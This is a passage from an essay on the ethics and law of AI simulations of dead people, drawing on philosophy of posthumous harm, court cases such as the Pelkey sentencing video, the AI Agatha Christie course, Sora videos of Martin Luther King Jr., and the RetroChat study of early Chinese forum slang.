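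George Pitcher replied in 1984 by granting that the dead, "if they exist at all, are so much dust", a line quoted in Franchitti's *I Owe It to Her*. But he distinguished the post-mortem person from the ante-mortem person, who was alive and wanted things, and argued that the ante-mortem person is the victim. On his account, a later event can make something true of an earlier time without causing anything to happen then. For example, if the world ended during the presidency after Ronald Reagan's, that would make it true during Reagan's own term that he was the second-to-last president. In the same way, if Lamarr wished that nobody would put words in her mouth, Harder's 2024 chatbot makes it true that her wish was going to fail, and the person harmed is Lamarr as she was when she held that wish.

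Joel Feinberg, a philosopher of law, eventually reached the same view. In the 1970s he held that people's interests outlive them and are themselves what is harmed. He withdrew this in 1984 because it treated each interest as "a little person in its own right". He instead dated the harm from when the living person acquired the interest.

Joan Callahan objected in 1987 that if an act done after someone's death harms the person who was once alive, whoever will do it must be to blame before doing anything. The usual reply, which seems adequate, is that blame can start with the act even if the harm starts earlier. A harder objection concerns wishes that people no longer have. Richard Brandt supposed that his six-year-old son wanted to spend his fiftieth birthday on a roller coaster. If the son no longer wants this at fifty, nobody harms him by ignoring the old wish. The dead no longer want anything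 either, so it is unclear why their old wishes should count.

One answer is that the son changed his mind and the dead did not. But if he had lost the wish through a blow to the head, we would still ignore it. Another is that some wishes depend on our continuing to hold them, while a wish for cremation does not. But a stubborn six-year-old might insist on the ride whether or not he still wanted it at fifty, and we would ignore that too. Heathwood finds difficulties with all the available replies. Defenders of posthumous harm can at least point out that Brandt's son has a later self who would have to sit in the roller coaster, while Lamarr has no later self whose wishes could be overridden.

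The most sustained recent defence of the view that the dead can be wronged is David Boonin's book *Dead Wrong* (2019). Chan (2023) summarises its main argument in *David Boonin, Dead Wrong*. Boonin begins with unfelt harm, such as infidelity that a partner never discovers. If such harm is possible, he argues, it must be because frustrating people's desires harms them. On this principle, a person need not be alive when the desire is frustrated, so acts after their death can harm them too. Chan points out that readers can reject parts of this argument and still reach a similar conclusion. Those who think secret infidelity is wrong because it breaks a promise will say the same of breaking a deathbed promise, whether or not it harms anyone.

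This matters because it suggests that the dead could be wronged without being harmed. Heathwood notes that people resist the idea of wronging the dead less than the idea of harming them, and that even Partridge, who denies that the dead can be harmed, accepts that they can be wronged. A sceptic about the second premise can therefore still object to simulating someone who was promised that it would not happen. Without a promise or something similar, the objection needs that premise, which is defensible but far from settled.

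### Duties to the living and to remains

Another approach is to say that the duty is owed to the living, most obviously to relatives. Spitale and Germani report that when fans made an unauthorised AI avatar of the late Chinese singer Qiao Renliang, his parents said that it "exposed scars". The rest of us also have a reason to want a general practice of respecting the dead, since we will die too and would rather not worry about how we will be treated. Scarre accepts both points, but observes that they only explain why we should be careful for the sake of the living. They also don't rule out many simulations, because some families love the chatbot and historical figures such as Darwin have no living mourners.

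Öhman and Floridi, in *An Ethical Framework for the Digital Afterlife Industry* (2018), base the duty to the dead on their remains instead. They argue that messages, photographs and profiles are part of what made the person who they were, rather than possessions like furniture, and become an "informational corpse" after death. They therefore borrow from the ethics code of the International Council of Museums, which requires museums to handle human remains in accordance with human dignity. Dignity does not depend on whether the dead are aware of anything. It also applies to groups, which has helped Indigenous peoples recover remains from museums.

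On this view a company may not use digital remains solely as a means to profit. Öhman and Floridi would have firms guarantee at least that:

- customers know how their data may appear after their death;
- the firm does not depict them radically differently from the bot they signed up for;
- people upload only data that belongs to them personally, which rules out making a bot of a dead relative or friend.

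The comparison with a corpse avoids the problem of the missing subject only if remains matter in themselves. Scarre doubts this even for physical remains, since people who think we can wrong the dead by abusing their bones do not usually think that the bones are the victim. Data, unlike bones, can also be copied. A museum takes a skeleton out of the ground to display it, while a chatbot's maker can copy letters and leave the originals in their box. A log of text messages between two people would belong to two informational corpses, or to one corpse and one living body. The comparison also leaves unclear what respect requires. We usually respect a corpse by burying it, but Patrick Stokes, in *Deletion as second death*, asks whether deleting a dead user's digital remains could itself be a harm.

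Öhman and Floridi's argument about money is stronger. They point out that a successful chatbot service will offer whichever version of the dead person appeals most to customers. A family might therefore get a simulated grandfather who is more agreeable than the real one was, and prefer him.

### A chatbot compared with a biography

Authors have always written about the dead without their consent. If that is acceptable, anyone defending the third premise needs to explain what a chatbot does that a biography does not.

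First-person speech is part of the answer, but plays have it too. Peter Shaffer's *Amadeus* (1979) gives the composer Antonio Salieri long speeches and makes him Mozart's jealous murderer, a portrayal Scarre calls wholly fictional. Few chatbots have done comparable damage to anyone's reputation. A frank biography can also invade privacy more deeply than a simulation, because biographers look for secrets and most chatbots are bland. So if reputation and privacy were the only interests at stake, a special rule for chatbots would be hard to justify.

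The difference is that Shaffer chose all of Salieri's words in one finished script, whereas a simulation keeps generating new ones in response to whatever strangers type. Spitale and Germani make a similar point about private papers, noting that someone might be content for their family to read their diary but not for an AI to generate new statements from it.

*Griefbots, Deadbots, Postmortem Avatars* (Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska, 2024) describes a fictional case that isolates this interest. Bianca uploads her late grandmother Laura's messages to a service called MaNana, which imitates Laura's dialect and even her typing errors. When the free trial ends, the service starts inserting advertisements. One evening, while Bianca is cooking carbonara from Laura's recipe, the simulated Laura advises her to order some from a delivery company instead. The remark reveals no secret, and because only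 Bianca heard it, Laura's reputation is intact. But an advertiser now influences what the simulated Laura recommends. If Laura cared about what her granddaughter would take to be her advice, the service has set that interest back.

The "if" matters because not everyone cares. Scarre considers a professor who is indifferent to what anyone will say of him after his death. Slander cannot harm him by frustrating a wish, because he has none on the matter. Following Kant, Scarre suggests that slander may still wrong him, since a moral agent's good name deserves respect whether or not the agent values it. That argument covers unflattering lies but hardly covers a harmless chatbot that discusses the professor's field. The third premise is therefore true of many people but probably not all, so it matters what a particular person wanted.

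### Explicit, inferred and impossible consent

Consent is explicit when people agree to a simulation themselves, knowing roughly what it will do. Daniel Dennett, for example, agreed to DigiDan on terms that included its deletion. Anna, a dying mother who is another of Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska's invented characters, helps build her own simulation by uploading her recordings to an app called Paren't and correcting the chatbot's replies. Morris and Brubaker call simulations people make of themselves "first-party" and divide those made by others into authorised and unauthorised. People could use a will to authorise a simulation they had no part in building.

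Inferred consent relies on evidence of what someone who was never asked would have wanted. Laura died before such services were widely known, but Bianca knew her well and might reasonably believe that Laura would not have minded. Such inferences are often fair, as when a family chooses the music for a funeral, but they are easily biased because the person making them usually wants the simulation. Fredric Kurzweil kept his papers, which suggests that he wanted someone to have them. This does not show that he would have liked a program to use them to answer questions, and it is even weaker evidence that he would have liked one to write new sentences.

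People cannot consent to something they could not have understood. Darwin neither agreed to be simulated nor refused, and his silence is not evidence of what he wanted. Asking what he would have said is little help because, as with DNA, his answer would depend on how someone explained it to him. His actual concern for his scientific reputation and his family's privacy is a better guide, since a simulation can respect or ignore both. Treating impossible consent as refusal would rule out simulating anyone who died before about 1950, even by methods that only quote them, while treating it as permission would leave the people least able to object without protection.

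According to Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska, OpenAI's policy in 2023 required chatbots that simulate another person to have that person's explicit consent or a clear label such as "simulated" or "parody". It exempted historical public figures. A label protects users from confusion but gives the simulated person no say, so on the argument set out here it cannot replace consent.

### Four hard cases

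Under this argument, other considerations can outweigh the dead person's claim. Chan regrets that Boonin says little about how to weigh them, beyond suggesting that stronger desires count for more. Her example is Paris in the late 1700s, when its cemeteries were overflowing. The dead would presumably not have wanted the authorities to move their bones to the Catacombs, where tourists now look at them, but the living needed the land. Scarre adds that if Pitcher and Feinberg are right, such conflicts are really between people who are alive now and people who were alive in the past, so the interests of the dead do not count for less merely because they are dead.

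Franz Kafka, who died in 1924, left notes asking his friend Max Brod to burn his unpublished papers unread. Brod instead published *The Trial* and *The Castle*. He argued that he had told Kafka he would refuse, so Kafka would have appointed someone else if he had been determined to have the papers burned. But Brod was inferring consent despite an explicit refusal, and he wanted to publish. A more convincing defence is that two great novels outweighed Kafka's wish. According to The Spectator, Öhman's later book holds Brod up as a model for handling digital remains. Even if Brod was right, the same defence would not cover a Kafka chatbot that drew on the diaries and letters. It would use papers Kafka wanted destroyed and add sentences he never wrote, and readers would gain little because they already have the novels. A chatbot that used only the stories he published himself would still add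 sentences he never wrote.

A museum might build an anonymous "villager of 1340" from court records, tax lists and archaeology. Consent is impossible, but it is also unclear whose consent would be needed, because the figure attributes no statement to any actual person. The third premise barely applies. The remaining risk is demeaning a whole class of people, for instance by portraying them all as stupid and filthy, and the remedy is accuracy. The case changes if the museum simulates a real woman whom a manor court fined for selling bad ale, and has the simulation discuss the fine under her name. She may have disputed it, and only the court's account survives.

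A dictator might gladly agree to a flattering simulation and forbid an honest one. Heathwood notes that defenders of posthumous harm can leave out wishes for things that are not worth wanting, and a wish for continued worship is plausibly one of these. Kant thought it quite proper to make a well-founded accusation against a dead person. So the dictator's refusal does not rule out an honest portrait. His agreement does not justify a dishonest one either, because it settles only his own complaint and not his victims'. His objection also does not show whether a portrait is honest, since the real Himmler would probably have objected to the repentant version in Historical Figures Chat too.

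Suppose that in 2026 a woman signs up for a chatbot that tells her grandchildren stories she has recorded. After her death, the company replaces the underlying model, adds a synthetic voice and lets the chatbot comment on the news. Öhman and Floridi foresaw this problem and meant their rule against radically different depictions to address it. But "radically" is vague, and some changes would make the chatbot more like her. It makes more sense to read her consent as covering a purpose, an audience and a kind of speech, rather than a particular version of the software. Her consent would then cover a new model that tells the same stories with fewer mistakes, but not a chatbot that gives its opinion of the latest election, however well it imitates her. Since she can no longer extend her consent, the company could keep the old functions or retire the chatbot.

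### Whether the claim fades with time

Scarre thinks that, leaving aside the distress to living people, it would be no worse to spread a scandalous story about Diana, Princess of Wales, than about Cleopatra. He argues that if the person wronged is the one who lived, it is irrelevant how long ago she lived, since both women had the same moral status. Kant had already claimed that someone who repeats an evil falsehood about him in a hundred years' time injures him now.

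Most people feel otherwise because several things do fade with time. Close relatives die, so a simulation distresses fewer people. Evidence of what the person wanted gets lost, and sympathy weakens. In an essay, the Prindle Institute, an ethics centre, asks why nobody seems to mind about the wishes of mummified Egyptians. It suggests that we can easily picture a friend who died recently as the living person whom disrespect would harm, which explains the feeling but doesn't justify it.

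Scarre allows that the claims of the dead can fade in one way. Most people care what their friends and children will think of them, but hardly at all about the opinions of strangers in the distant future. If a person's concerns extended only a generation or two, there may be no interests left to set back after that. The strength of a claim therefore depends on what the person cared about rather than on how long ago they died. Egyptians who could afford it went to great trouble to preserve their bodies and names for ever, and some tomb inscriptions ask passers-by to speak the name of the dead. Their claim should be among the strongest, far stronger than that of a Victorian who expected to be forgotten. Saying their names might honour that claim, while putting a mummy on display probably does not.

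For historical chatbots, then, a person's date of death is a poor substitute for considering what they cared about. The date is still a reasonable guide to privacy, because a secret can do much less harm once everyone it concerned has died.

### Donors, recipients and users

Most of this argument concerns one person, but a deadbot involves several. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska divide them into data donors, whose data goes into the simulation; data recipients, who hold that data after the donor's death; and service interactants, the intended users. One person can have two roles. Bianca, for example, holds Laura's messages and talks to the deadbot made from them. Donors may not have given their data willingly, and Laura did not.

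To protect donors, Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska want services to encourage people to give explicit consent while they are alive. While a relative is building a deadbot, the service should ask questions such as whether the dead person ever gave instructions about personal belongings. It should also have a dignified procedure for retiring deadbots, on request or after a long period without use. Bianca could close her MaNana account but could not dispose of the simulated Laura.

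Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska reject Öhman and Floridi's ban on simulating relatives as unfeasible, partly because a company could not easily verify the donor's consent. This is a weak reason by itself, since they also want to restrict deadbots to adults, and companies struggle to verify ages too. A stronger reason is that a ban would also prevent cases like Laura's from going well. But prompts leave the decision with the person who wants the deadbot, so the donor's consent is the least protected item on their list.

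The age limit comes from the story of Anna and her eight-year-old son, Sam. Anna's deadbot tells Sam that she will always be there for him, and then begins to describe a meeting in person. Anna had consented and taken great care, but this did not protect Sam. For adults, Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska recommend warnings about psychological risks, drawn up with specialists, and plain information about what the software is. They consider an earlier proposal to regulate deadbots as medical devices too restrictive, and too narrow because people like Bianca are no longer grieving.

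Their principle of mutual consent requires agreement from the users as well as the donor. In the third story Henry, who is dying, secretly prepares a deadbot for his adult children. Simon ignores the invitation and keeps receiving reminders, some of them written by the simulated Henry. Rebecca uses it until the daily conversations exhaust her, then feels guilty about stopping. Under the principle, the company would have had to ask both of them before making contact. Users should also be able to withdraw later in a way that gives them some closure, and deadbots should stay on dedicated platforms, with no notifications outside them. Historical public figures are exempt from the ban on appearing in public online spaces, but the principle could still apply in a classroom, where a pupil may have no way to decline a conversation with a simulated Anne Frank.

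All three stories are invented, so they show what could go wrong but not how often it does. They are also more useful for thinking about refusal at the start than about disagreement later. Rebecca and Simon ask the company to switch off the deadbot of their father, Henry, but the company declines because he has paid for twenty years. The retirement procedure would let the relative who built a deadbot end it, but Henry built this one himself. Rebecca might also have wanted to keep it while Simon wanted it gone.

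## Who may decide for a dead person

Simon and Rebecca had no say over their father's deadbot. Real families usually have some, but people tend to confuse its different forms. A family can own the dead person's material, such as the paper of a letter or the copyright in its wording. It can have the right to license the person's likeness, which means allowing or refusing the use of their name, face or voice. It can also have the authority to say what the person would have wanted.

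Different people can hold these powers. A letter normally belongs to whoever received it, while the copyright passes to the writer's heirs. The heirs may have sold the right to use the writer's face on merchandise, and the only person who knows what the writer would have thought of that may be an old friend who holds none of these rights.

### Christopher Pelkey in court

In 2021, Gabriel Horcasitas shot and killed Christopher Pelkey in a confrontation at a traffic light. A jury convicted Horcasitas of manslaughter, and Pelkey's family prepared statements for the sentencing hearing in an Arizona court in May 2025. At the hearing, his sister, Stacey Wales, played a video in which an AI rendering of Pelkey spoke of forgiveness. Wales told Gault (2026), in *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge*, that she wrote every word of the script herself. The AI supplied the face and voice.

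The figure began by saying that it was a version of Pelkey recreated with AI, and the video included real footage of him. But the figure also called itself a true representation of who he was. It said, "I believe in forgiveness and in God who forgives," and told Horcasitas that in another life they could have been friends.

Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026) quotes the judge, Todd Lang, as saying "I loved that AI" and adding that it felt genuine and that Pelkey's "obvious forgiveness" matched the character others had described. Lang also said he had not heard Pelkey ask for the maximum sentence. He then imposed the maximum, ten and a half years, although the prosecution had asked for nine and the defence for seven.

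Whether the script expressed forgiveness of Horcasitas is disputed. At a Harvard panel on 27 October 2026 with Leah Plunkett, a legal scholar, and Kathleen Coleman, a classicist, Wales said she had left out anything she was not sure her brother would say, so she had not made him forgive his killer or request a particular sentence (O'Grady, 2026, *'Digital resurrection' leaves legal, moral questions to the living*). But according to a 2025 News-Press NOW report, she wrote the script knowing that he would have forgiven his killer. The judge heard forgiveness in the script, though its wording allows both accounts, since believing in forgiveness is not quite the same as forgiving.

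Wales told the Harvard audience that she had wanted the maximum sentence, and PetaPixel's *Slain Man’s AI-Generated Avatar Delivered a First-of-its-Kind Victim Statement in Court* (2025) quotes her saying that the goal was "to make the judge cry". She says she tried to keep her anger out of the script, and there is no reason to doubt her. But portraying Pelkey as merciful also made him a more sympathetic victim, which could favour a longer sentence. Someone who speaks for the dead can therefore serve their own aims even if they believe every line they write.

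Soon after the hearing, Maura Grossman, who studies AI in court cases, saw no major legal or ethical problem with the video because a judge rather than a jury had watched it and it wasn't formally evidence, according to OPB's *After an Arizona man was shot* (2025). The Arizona Court of Appeals disagreed. On 30 September 2026 it upheld the conviction but threw out the sentence, even though Horcasitas had not objected to the video at the hearing.

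The state had argued that Wales was close to her brother, Pelkey, and that the video agreed with a statement he had written himself, which another brother read aloud at the hearing. *Admissibility Of AI Video Of Homicide Victim At Issue In Arizona Appeal* (Mealey's, 2026) adds the argument that the video was clearly credited to Wales. The court accepted the real footage but found the synthetic speech unreliable. It held that the video "erases the interpretive distance" between what the family believed Pelkey would have said and his own voice, and that "no disclaimer could cure that error". Judges had earlier allowed photographs of a murdered police officer's children at his grave, but those photographs recorded a real event.

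Nobody in the case disputed the family's right to use their photographs of Pelkey or his face, and the court did not stop Wales from telling a judge what she thinks her brother believed. She told Gault that "Chris's sentiment does not change," and she is ready to read the same script aloud at the new hearing, before the same judge.

The ruling concerned fairness to a defendant, so it doesn't follow that a museum must drop first-person speech. Its reasoning about attribution applies more widely, because people can read on a label that software made the voice and still not know that a relative chose the opinions. Coleman raised a further difficulty at Harvard, saying that "nobody is ever completely predictable," however sure the scriptwriter is.

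### Agatha Christie's family

The crime novelist Agatha Christie died in 1976. In April 2025 BBC Maestro, a company that sells online courses, released eleven video lessons in which she appears to teach writing. The actor Vivien Keene performed the script, and technicians used AI to put Christie's face and voice onto the performance. The simulated Christie cannot answer questions, and her family saw everything she says in advance. Their approval therefore means more than it could for a chatbot, which composes its own replies.

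*AI Agatha* (Pickard, 2025) describes an unusually thorough approval process. Christie's great-grandson James Prichard, who runs the company that manages her estate, gave his father a veto on the grounds that his father knew her better than anyone still alive. The family signed off each stage and approved the script, the likeness and the idea of having Christie present the course instead of a scholar. Prichard also made the producers agree to abandon the project if the result wasn't good enough, even after they had spent tens of thousands of pounds.

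BBC Studios' publicity piece *The Mystery of Agatha Christie’s Writing Methods Brought to Life* says that Christie teaches "in her own words". But the scholars who wrote the script combined and paraphrased statements from her letters, interviews and autobiography, according to a newspaper report excerpted in Up@dawn 2.0's *Agatha Christie, Who Died in 1976, Will See You in Class* (2025). Mark Aldridge, who led them, said they had not made up any of her advice. The voice is also a blend, because some of the syllables Keene spoke are not in any recording of Christie.

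The Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz called BBC Maestro's Agatha Christie course "extremely problematic". In KFI AM 640's *Agatha Christie's Ghostly Comeback* (2025), she objects that Christie cannot consent and that a lifelike figure blurs the boundary between the real woman and the imitation. Michael Levine, the head of BBC Maestro, replied "We hope" when asked whether Christie would have approved.

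Keene studied the surviving clips and found a shy woman who "doesn't really like being interviewed". She might have been glad to pass on her advice but hated delivering it to a camera. The scholars' care with her words doesn't resolve whether she would have wanted to do so.

In Religion Unplugged's *Making AI Dead Facsimiles Raises Ethical Quandaries*, the ethicists Nir Eisikovits and Daniel Feldman doubt that an estate's agreement settles the matter, even though trustees legally represent the dead. This is partly because reputations may depend on the dead being unable to keep reappearing. They also describe a concert planned for Israel's independence celebrations in 2025, at which AI versions of four dead singers were to perform with a living one, Yardena Arazi. She withdrew and the event did not happen. Families could have judged fairly easily whether the singers would have liked the songs.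 They would have found it much harder to know whether the singers would have wanted to perform at a ceremony organised by the current government, and an audience would probably have taken their presence as support for that government. Christie's course stays close to things she said, so a mistake about her wishes would matter less.

### What a relative's approval can justify

Medicine has the longest experience of relatives deciding for someone who can't. Doctors ask the relatives for a substituted judgement, meaning the choice the patient would make rather than the one the relative prefers. Researchers can test how well relatives do this by giving the same hypothetical cases to them and to patients who can still answer. When David Shalowitz and two colleagues pooled 16 such studies in 2006, the relatives and other surrogates predicted the patient's choice 68% of the time. They did no better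 when the patient had chosen them for the role or had discussed treatment with them beforehand.

Those questions were about medical treatment, which families sometimes discuss. Few people have said whether they would like to teach a course by video fifty years after their death. Hospitals accept a proxy who may be wrong because someone must decide, and delay is also a decision. Nobody has to build a simulation, so the case for acting on a guess about the dead person's wishes is weaker.

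A relative's approval still removes the relative's own grounds for complaint, which are real when a simulation might cause distress. It can also give the makers lawful access to letters and recordings, and provide evidence of what the person was like. But it cannot make new sentences the dead person's own or waive other people's claims. For example, Wales could not agree on Horcasitas's behalf to the use of an unreliable statement at his sentencing.

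Licence fees give a relative another reason to guess that the dead person would have approved of the simulation. Giving Prichard a veto helps because he remembered Christie and could stop the project. It would have been even more reassuring if neither man had belonged to the family whose company licenses her work.

### What the law gives to heirs

At Harvard, Plunkett called the law on these questions "deeply unsettled terrain", and said that even survivors who own the recordings may not know what they are allowed to do with them. The legal scholar Victoria Haneman observes in *The Law of Digital Resurrection* (2025) that the law does not yet recognise a "digital right to be dead". The existing rules are mostly about licensing.

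California treats a dead person's identity much like property. For 70 years after death, its Civil Code protects the name, voice, signature, photograph and likeness of people whose identity had commercial value when they died or gained it through their death. Since January 2025, the Code has also covered digital replicas. Anyone who puts a highly realistic computer-generated version of such a person's voice or likeness into a film or sound recording without the rights holders' consent owes at least $10,000. News, scholarship, satire and many biographical portrayals are exempt. The identities of ordinary people usually have no commercial value, so the law usually doesn't protect them. A chatbot that only writes in a dead person's style probably isn't a replica of their voice or likeness.

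New York's protection lasts 40 years and covers only people who lived in the state and died on or after 29 May 2021, which leaves out nearly everyone a museum would simulate. A separate rule for digital replicas of performers originally let producers avoid liability by printing a disclaimer in the credits, but in December 2025 the governor signed an amendment that requires consent from heirs or executors.

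The European Union's data protection regulation leaves member states to set the rules for dead people's data. French law lets people leave instructions for their data after death, and Italian law lets relatives exercise some of the dead person's rights unless that person forbade it. The regulation does protect living people who appear in a dead person's messages, so a company that builds a deadbot from those messages still has duties to the living people in them.

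German law gives the most weight to what the dead person wanted. In 1999, in a case that Marlene Dietrich's daughter brought over merchandise, the Federal Court of Justice held that the commercial rights in a person's identity pass to the heirs, who may use them only in line with the person's express or presumed wishes. These rights last ten years after death. A separate protection of the person's dignity can last longer, though it weakens as memory of the person fades. Close relatives can enforce this protection but cannot sell it.

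Under China's Civil Code, a dead person's spouse, children and parents can sue over misuse of the dead person's name, portrait, reputation or privacy. Other close relatives can sue if none of these survive. In December 2025, the country's internet regulator published a draft rule that would bar human-like chatbot services from simulating the relatives of elderly users. A family's consent would make no difference, because the rule protects the user. Denmark's government proposed in 2025 to protect people from realistic digital imitations until 50 years after their death.

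### Martin Luther King Jr. in OpenAI's video app

OpenAI opened Sora, an app for making and sharing AI videos, at the end of September 2025. It required living people to opt in before others could depict them, but it let users depict historical figures freely. Within days people were sharing videos of Martin Luther King Jr., some of them racist, including one in which he made monkey noises during his "I Have a Dream" speech. His daughter Bernice King publicly asked people to stop.

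On 16 October OpenAI and King's estate said in a joint statement that the company had paused videos of King while it strengthened its safeguards. OpenAI said there was a strong free speech interest in portraying historical figures, but that public figures and their families should ultimately control the use of their likeness. Representatives of other dead people could also ask OpenAI to block videos of them.

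King's family was well placed to press OpenAI. It has a corporate estate, King's worldwide fame, and a 1982 Georgia Supreme Court ruling, in a dispute over plastic busts of King, that his right to control commercial use of his likeness survived his death. A family without these advantages first had to find the videos and then prove that it represented the dead person. The arrangement also let relatives refuse videos whether or not they were degrading, so the block covered a teacher's careful reconstruction as well as the videos of King making monkey noises.

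### Relatives who disagree, and people who have none

King's children have not always agreed. In 2014 the three who controlled his estate voted two to one to sell his Nobel medal and the Bible he had carried. Bernice King, who was outvoted, refused to hand them over, and the estate sued her. They settled in 2016. If the vote had been about an AI version of their father, OpenAI would have had a valid answer from the estate while Bernice told the public that it was wrong.

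California also settles such disputes by share. Heirs who together hold more than half of the right can license it for all of them, so if children hold equal shares, two out of three can overrule the other, while two must agree. This is a sensible way to manage an asset but a poor way to find out what someone wanted, because a two-to-one vote mainly shows that nobody is sure. A serious objection from someone who knew the person well is therefore a good reason to hold back from creating new first-person speech, even when the law lets the majority proceed. Publishing existing letters needs less agreement, since the person at least wrote them.

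People with no heirs lose even this protection. In California, the right ends at death if the person has not transferred it and leaves no spouse, children, grandchildren or parents. China makes an exception for people it officially honours as heroes and martyrs, and public prosecutors can sue on their behalf. Most people without heirs can be protected only by whoever keeps their papers. An archive that owns a woman's letters knows no more about what she would have wanted than its catalogue records. It can still refuse to supply the letters to a project that would generate new statements in her name, and it has less reason than an heir to be tempted by the fee.

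### Lawful and wrong, unlawful and right

In February 2018, a Super Bowl advertisement for Ram trucks used a recording of Martin Luther King Jr.'s sermon "The Drum Major Instinct". The ad was lawful because the estate's licensing company had approved it. But in the same sermon, King had mocked advertisers for persuading people that they needed a particular kind of car, which is strong evidence that he would have opposed this use of his voice. A simulated King reading a new script for the trucks would be worse, because viewers would have no original sermon to check it against.

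Laura, the grandmother whose deadbot recommends a delivery company, would probably have no claim in California either, because her identity had no commercial value while she was alive. Anne Frank died in 1945, so even a 70-year right would have expired before a classroom chatbot simulated her.

Copyright can also give makers a bad incentive to invent a dead person's words instead of quoting them. The makers of the film *Selma* (2014) could not use King's speeches because the estate had licensed the film rights elsewhere, so the director, Ava DuVernay, wrote new ones in his style. Similarly, a chatbot's maker needs the heirs' permission to quote the letters of someone who died recently, but may not need it to invent sentences that sound like the letters.

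The law can also stop portrayals that deserve to exist. Klaus Mann based the main character of his novel *Mephisto* (1936), an actor who prospers under the Nazis, on the real actor Gustaf Gründgens. After Gründgens died, his adopted son sued to prevent a West German edition and won. In 1971 the Federal Constitutional Court split evenly, which left the ban in place. Gründgens would surely have refused consent, and his heir represented his wishes accurately, but that was a poor reason to keep readers from a novel about how artists served the regime. A publisher printed it in West Germany in 1981 despite the ban, and nobody went to court to stop it.

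## Simulating closed online communities

A closed forum has no heirs, and most of the people who posted on it are probably still alive. Tianya, a Chinese discussion site that opened in 1999, claimed more than 130 million registered users in 2022. It went offline on 1 April 2023 because it owed money to its data centre. *The Rise and Fall of China's OG Social Media Platforms* (Zhao, 2023) describes a woman who had used Tianya for two decades and was still mourning it months after it closed.

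Saved copies can preserve much of a closed forum's text, but members can no longer post a remark and get an answer. Slang depends on that exchange. The Chinese word *bei* marks the passive. After reports that some colleges had improved their employment figures by assigning graduates fake job contracts, internet users began to say that a graduate "was employed", as though employment were something done to him. They later said that people "were volunteered" or "were made happy". *RetroChat* (Zhou, Fu and colleagues, 2025) treats expressions like these as online heritage. An archive can store and explain the phrases, but the joke worked because other people applied the formula to new absurdities.

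Manners also depend on the exchange between members. One woman recalled hating it when friends visited her personal page without leaving a "footprint", which she considered basic courtesy. A saved copy of her page would show the footprints but not her annoyance when a friend didn't leave one.

### RetroChat

Zhou and colleagues argue that web archives miss this interaction, so they built a chatbot that speaks the way Chinese internet users once did. They first interviewed five people aged 34 to 43 who had used Chinese social networks early on. All five said online chat before 2010 looked distinctly different from today's. Several remembered using slang mainly with friends or where nobody knew their real names. One woman had avoided it on Xiaonei, a social network for students, because her classmates and teachers were there.

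The team could not use instant messages from the period because private chat logs are confidential and many of the services had closed. Instead, they compared three forums saved in the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's collection of web pages. MOP had the most captures, but only from 2004 onwards, while Tianya's covered 1999 to 2011. The team collected 156,852 characters of conversation from Tianya, about the length of a novel, and replaced identifying details with aliases. If the posts averaged 50 characters, that would be about 3,100 posts from a site with millions of users.

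The chatbot runs on GPT-4 with a persona prompt. The team sorted the Tianya material by style of expression, with examples, and added an index of slang by year and a list of nicknames once popular with people born in the 1980s and 1990s. The prompt begins, "You are a netizen of Chinese social networks representing 2000-2010 online expression." It includes instructions to avoid modern terms, admit ignorance when appropriate, and use slang most heavily for 2010 and less for earlier years.

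People talk to RetroChat through MSN Messenger 8.1, a 2007 chat program that the third-party service Escargot has made usable again. The team added a cathode-ray monitor, a mechanical keyboard and a ball mouse. The setting doesn't quite match the text, because people wrote the Tianya posts for a crowd of strangers, while RetroChat uses their style in a private chat, as a friend would.

Eighteen people tried the chatbot for up to 30 minutes each and then talked the researchers through their chat logs. Seven took up old slang. One described his part in a team project as "getting soy sauce", which means being a bystander. Eight spoke of nostalgia, but others were less convinced. One man found the voice "a bit over the top" and said people had used some of its terms only in particular situations. A woman found it contrived and too quick to reply, and another compared it to a stereotypical high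 school student.

The study offers reasonable evidence that people who once used this slang can fall back into it in the right setting, but little evidence that the Tianya material prompted them to. The researchers had told participants to imagine themselves in the early days of Chinese social networks, and did not test an ordinary chatbot on the same old equipment. All seven people who used slang already knew it. One of them used *lanshou*, a comic mispronunciation of "feeling awful" that became famous through a video in 2016, six years after the period that RetroChat represents.

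Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their study cannot show what younger people would make of the chatbot, because everyone in the sample had used early Chinese social networks. Sixteen of the eighteen participants had university degrees. The researchers describe a "non-mainstream" subculture of the 2000s, whose followers wrote in distorted characters called Martian script. Many of these followers were young migrant workers who faced harsh conditions in the cities. A panel made up mostly of graduates might not notice if a simulated netizen failed to write like members of this subculture. The researchers also did not require participants to have written on Tianya, so some may have been poorly placed to judge whether the chatbot sounded like Tianya's members.

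### One netizen and a thousand members

The simulated netizen in RetroChat does not represent a specific person. In one conversation it introduced itself as a "GG" (slang for a young man) from north-eastern China, a biography the model made up. The members of a real community know different things, disagree, and remember who said what last week. A single netizen answers every question in one voice, so it matters whose opinions it reflects.

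A model trained on a closed forum's archive may learn mostly from a few prolific members. Suppose a forum had 1,000 members and its archive holds 10,000 posts. If ten regulars wrote 600 posts each and the other 990 members wrote about four each, 60% of the posts would come from 1% of the members. If the regulars' posts were also twice as long as everyone else's, they would supply 75% of the text, while members who only read would supply none. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) reports that participation was lopsided on Voat, a Reddit-like forum that closed in 2020.

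Now suppose that the members disagreed about whether to let companies advertise on the forum. Eight of the ten regulars were in favour, and so were 396 of the other 990, which is 40%. That makes 404 supporters among 1,000 members, a clear minority. But if everyone's posts matched their views, the archive would lean the other way:

share of posts in favour = (0.8 × 6,000 + 0.4 × 4,000) / 10,000 = 64%

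A chatbot that reproduced the archive exactly would back advertising 64 times out of 100. Chatbots often exaggerate such majorities, because their makers adjust a setting called temperature, T, which makes likely replies even likelier when it is below 1. If there are two possible replies with original probabilities p and 1 − p, the first one's probability becomes

p^(1/T) / (p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T))

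With p = 0.64 and T = 0.5, this gives 76%, and the figure approaches 100% as T approaches zero. A view that two-fifths of the members held could therefore become the only one visitors hear.

A simulation can leave out small groups entirely. If 50 of the less active members were migrant workers with four posts each, they would be 5% of the members and have written 2% of the posts. If the maker gave the model 50 randomly chosen posts to imitate, there would be about a 36% chance (0.98 to the power of 50) that none were by the migrant workers.

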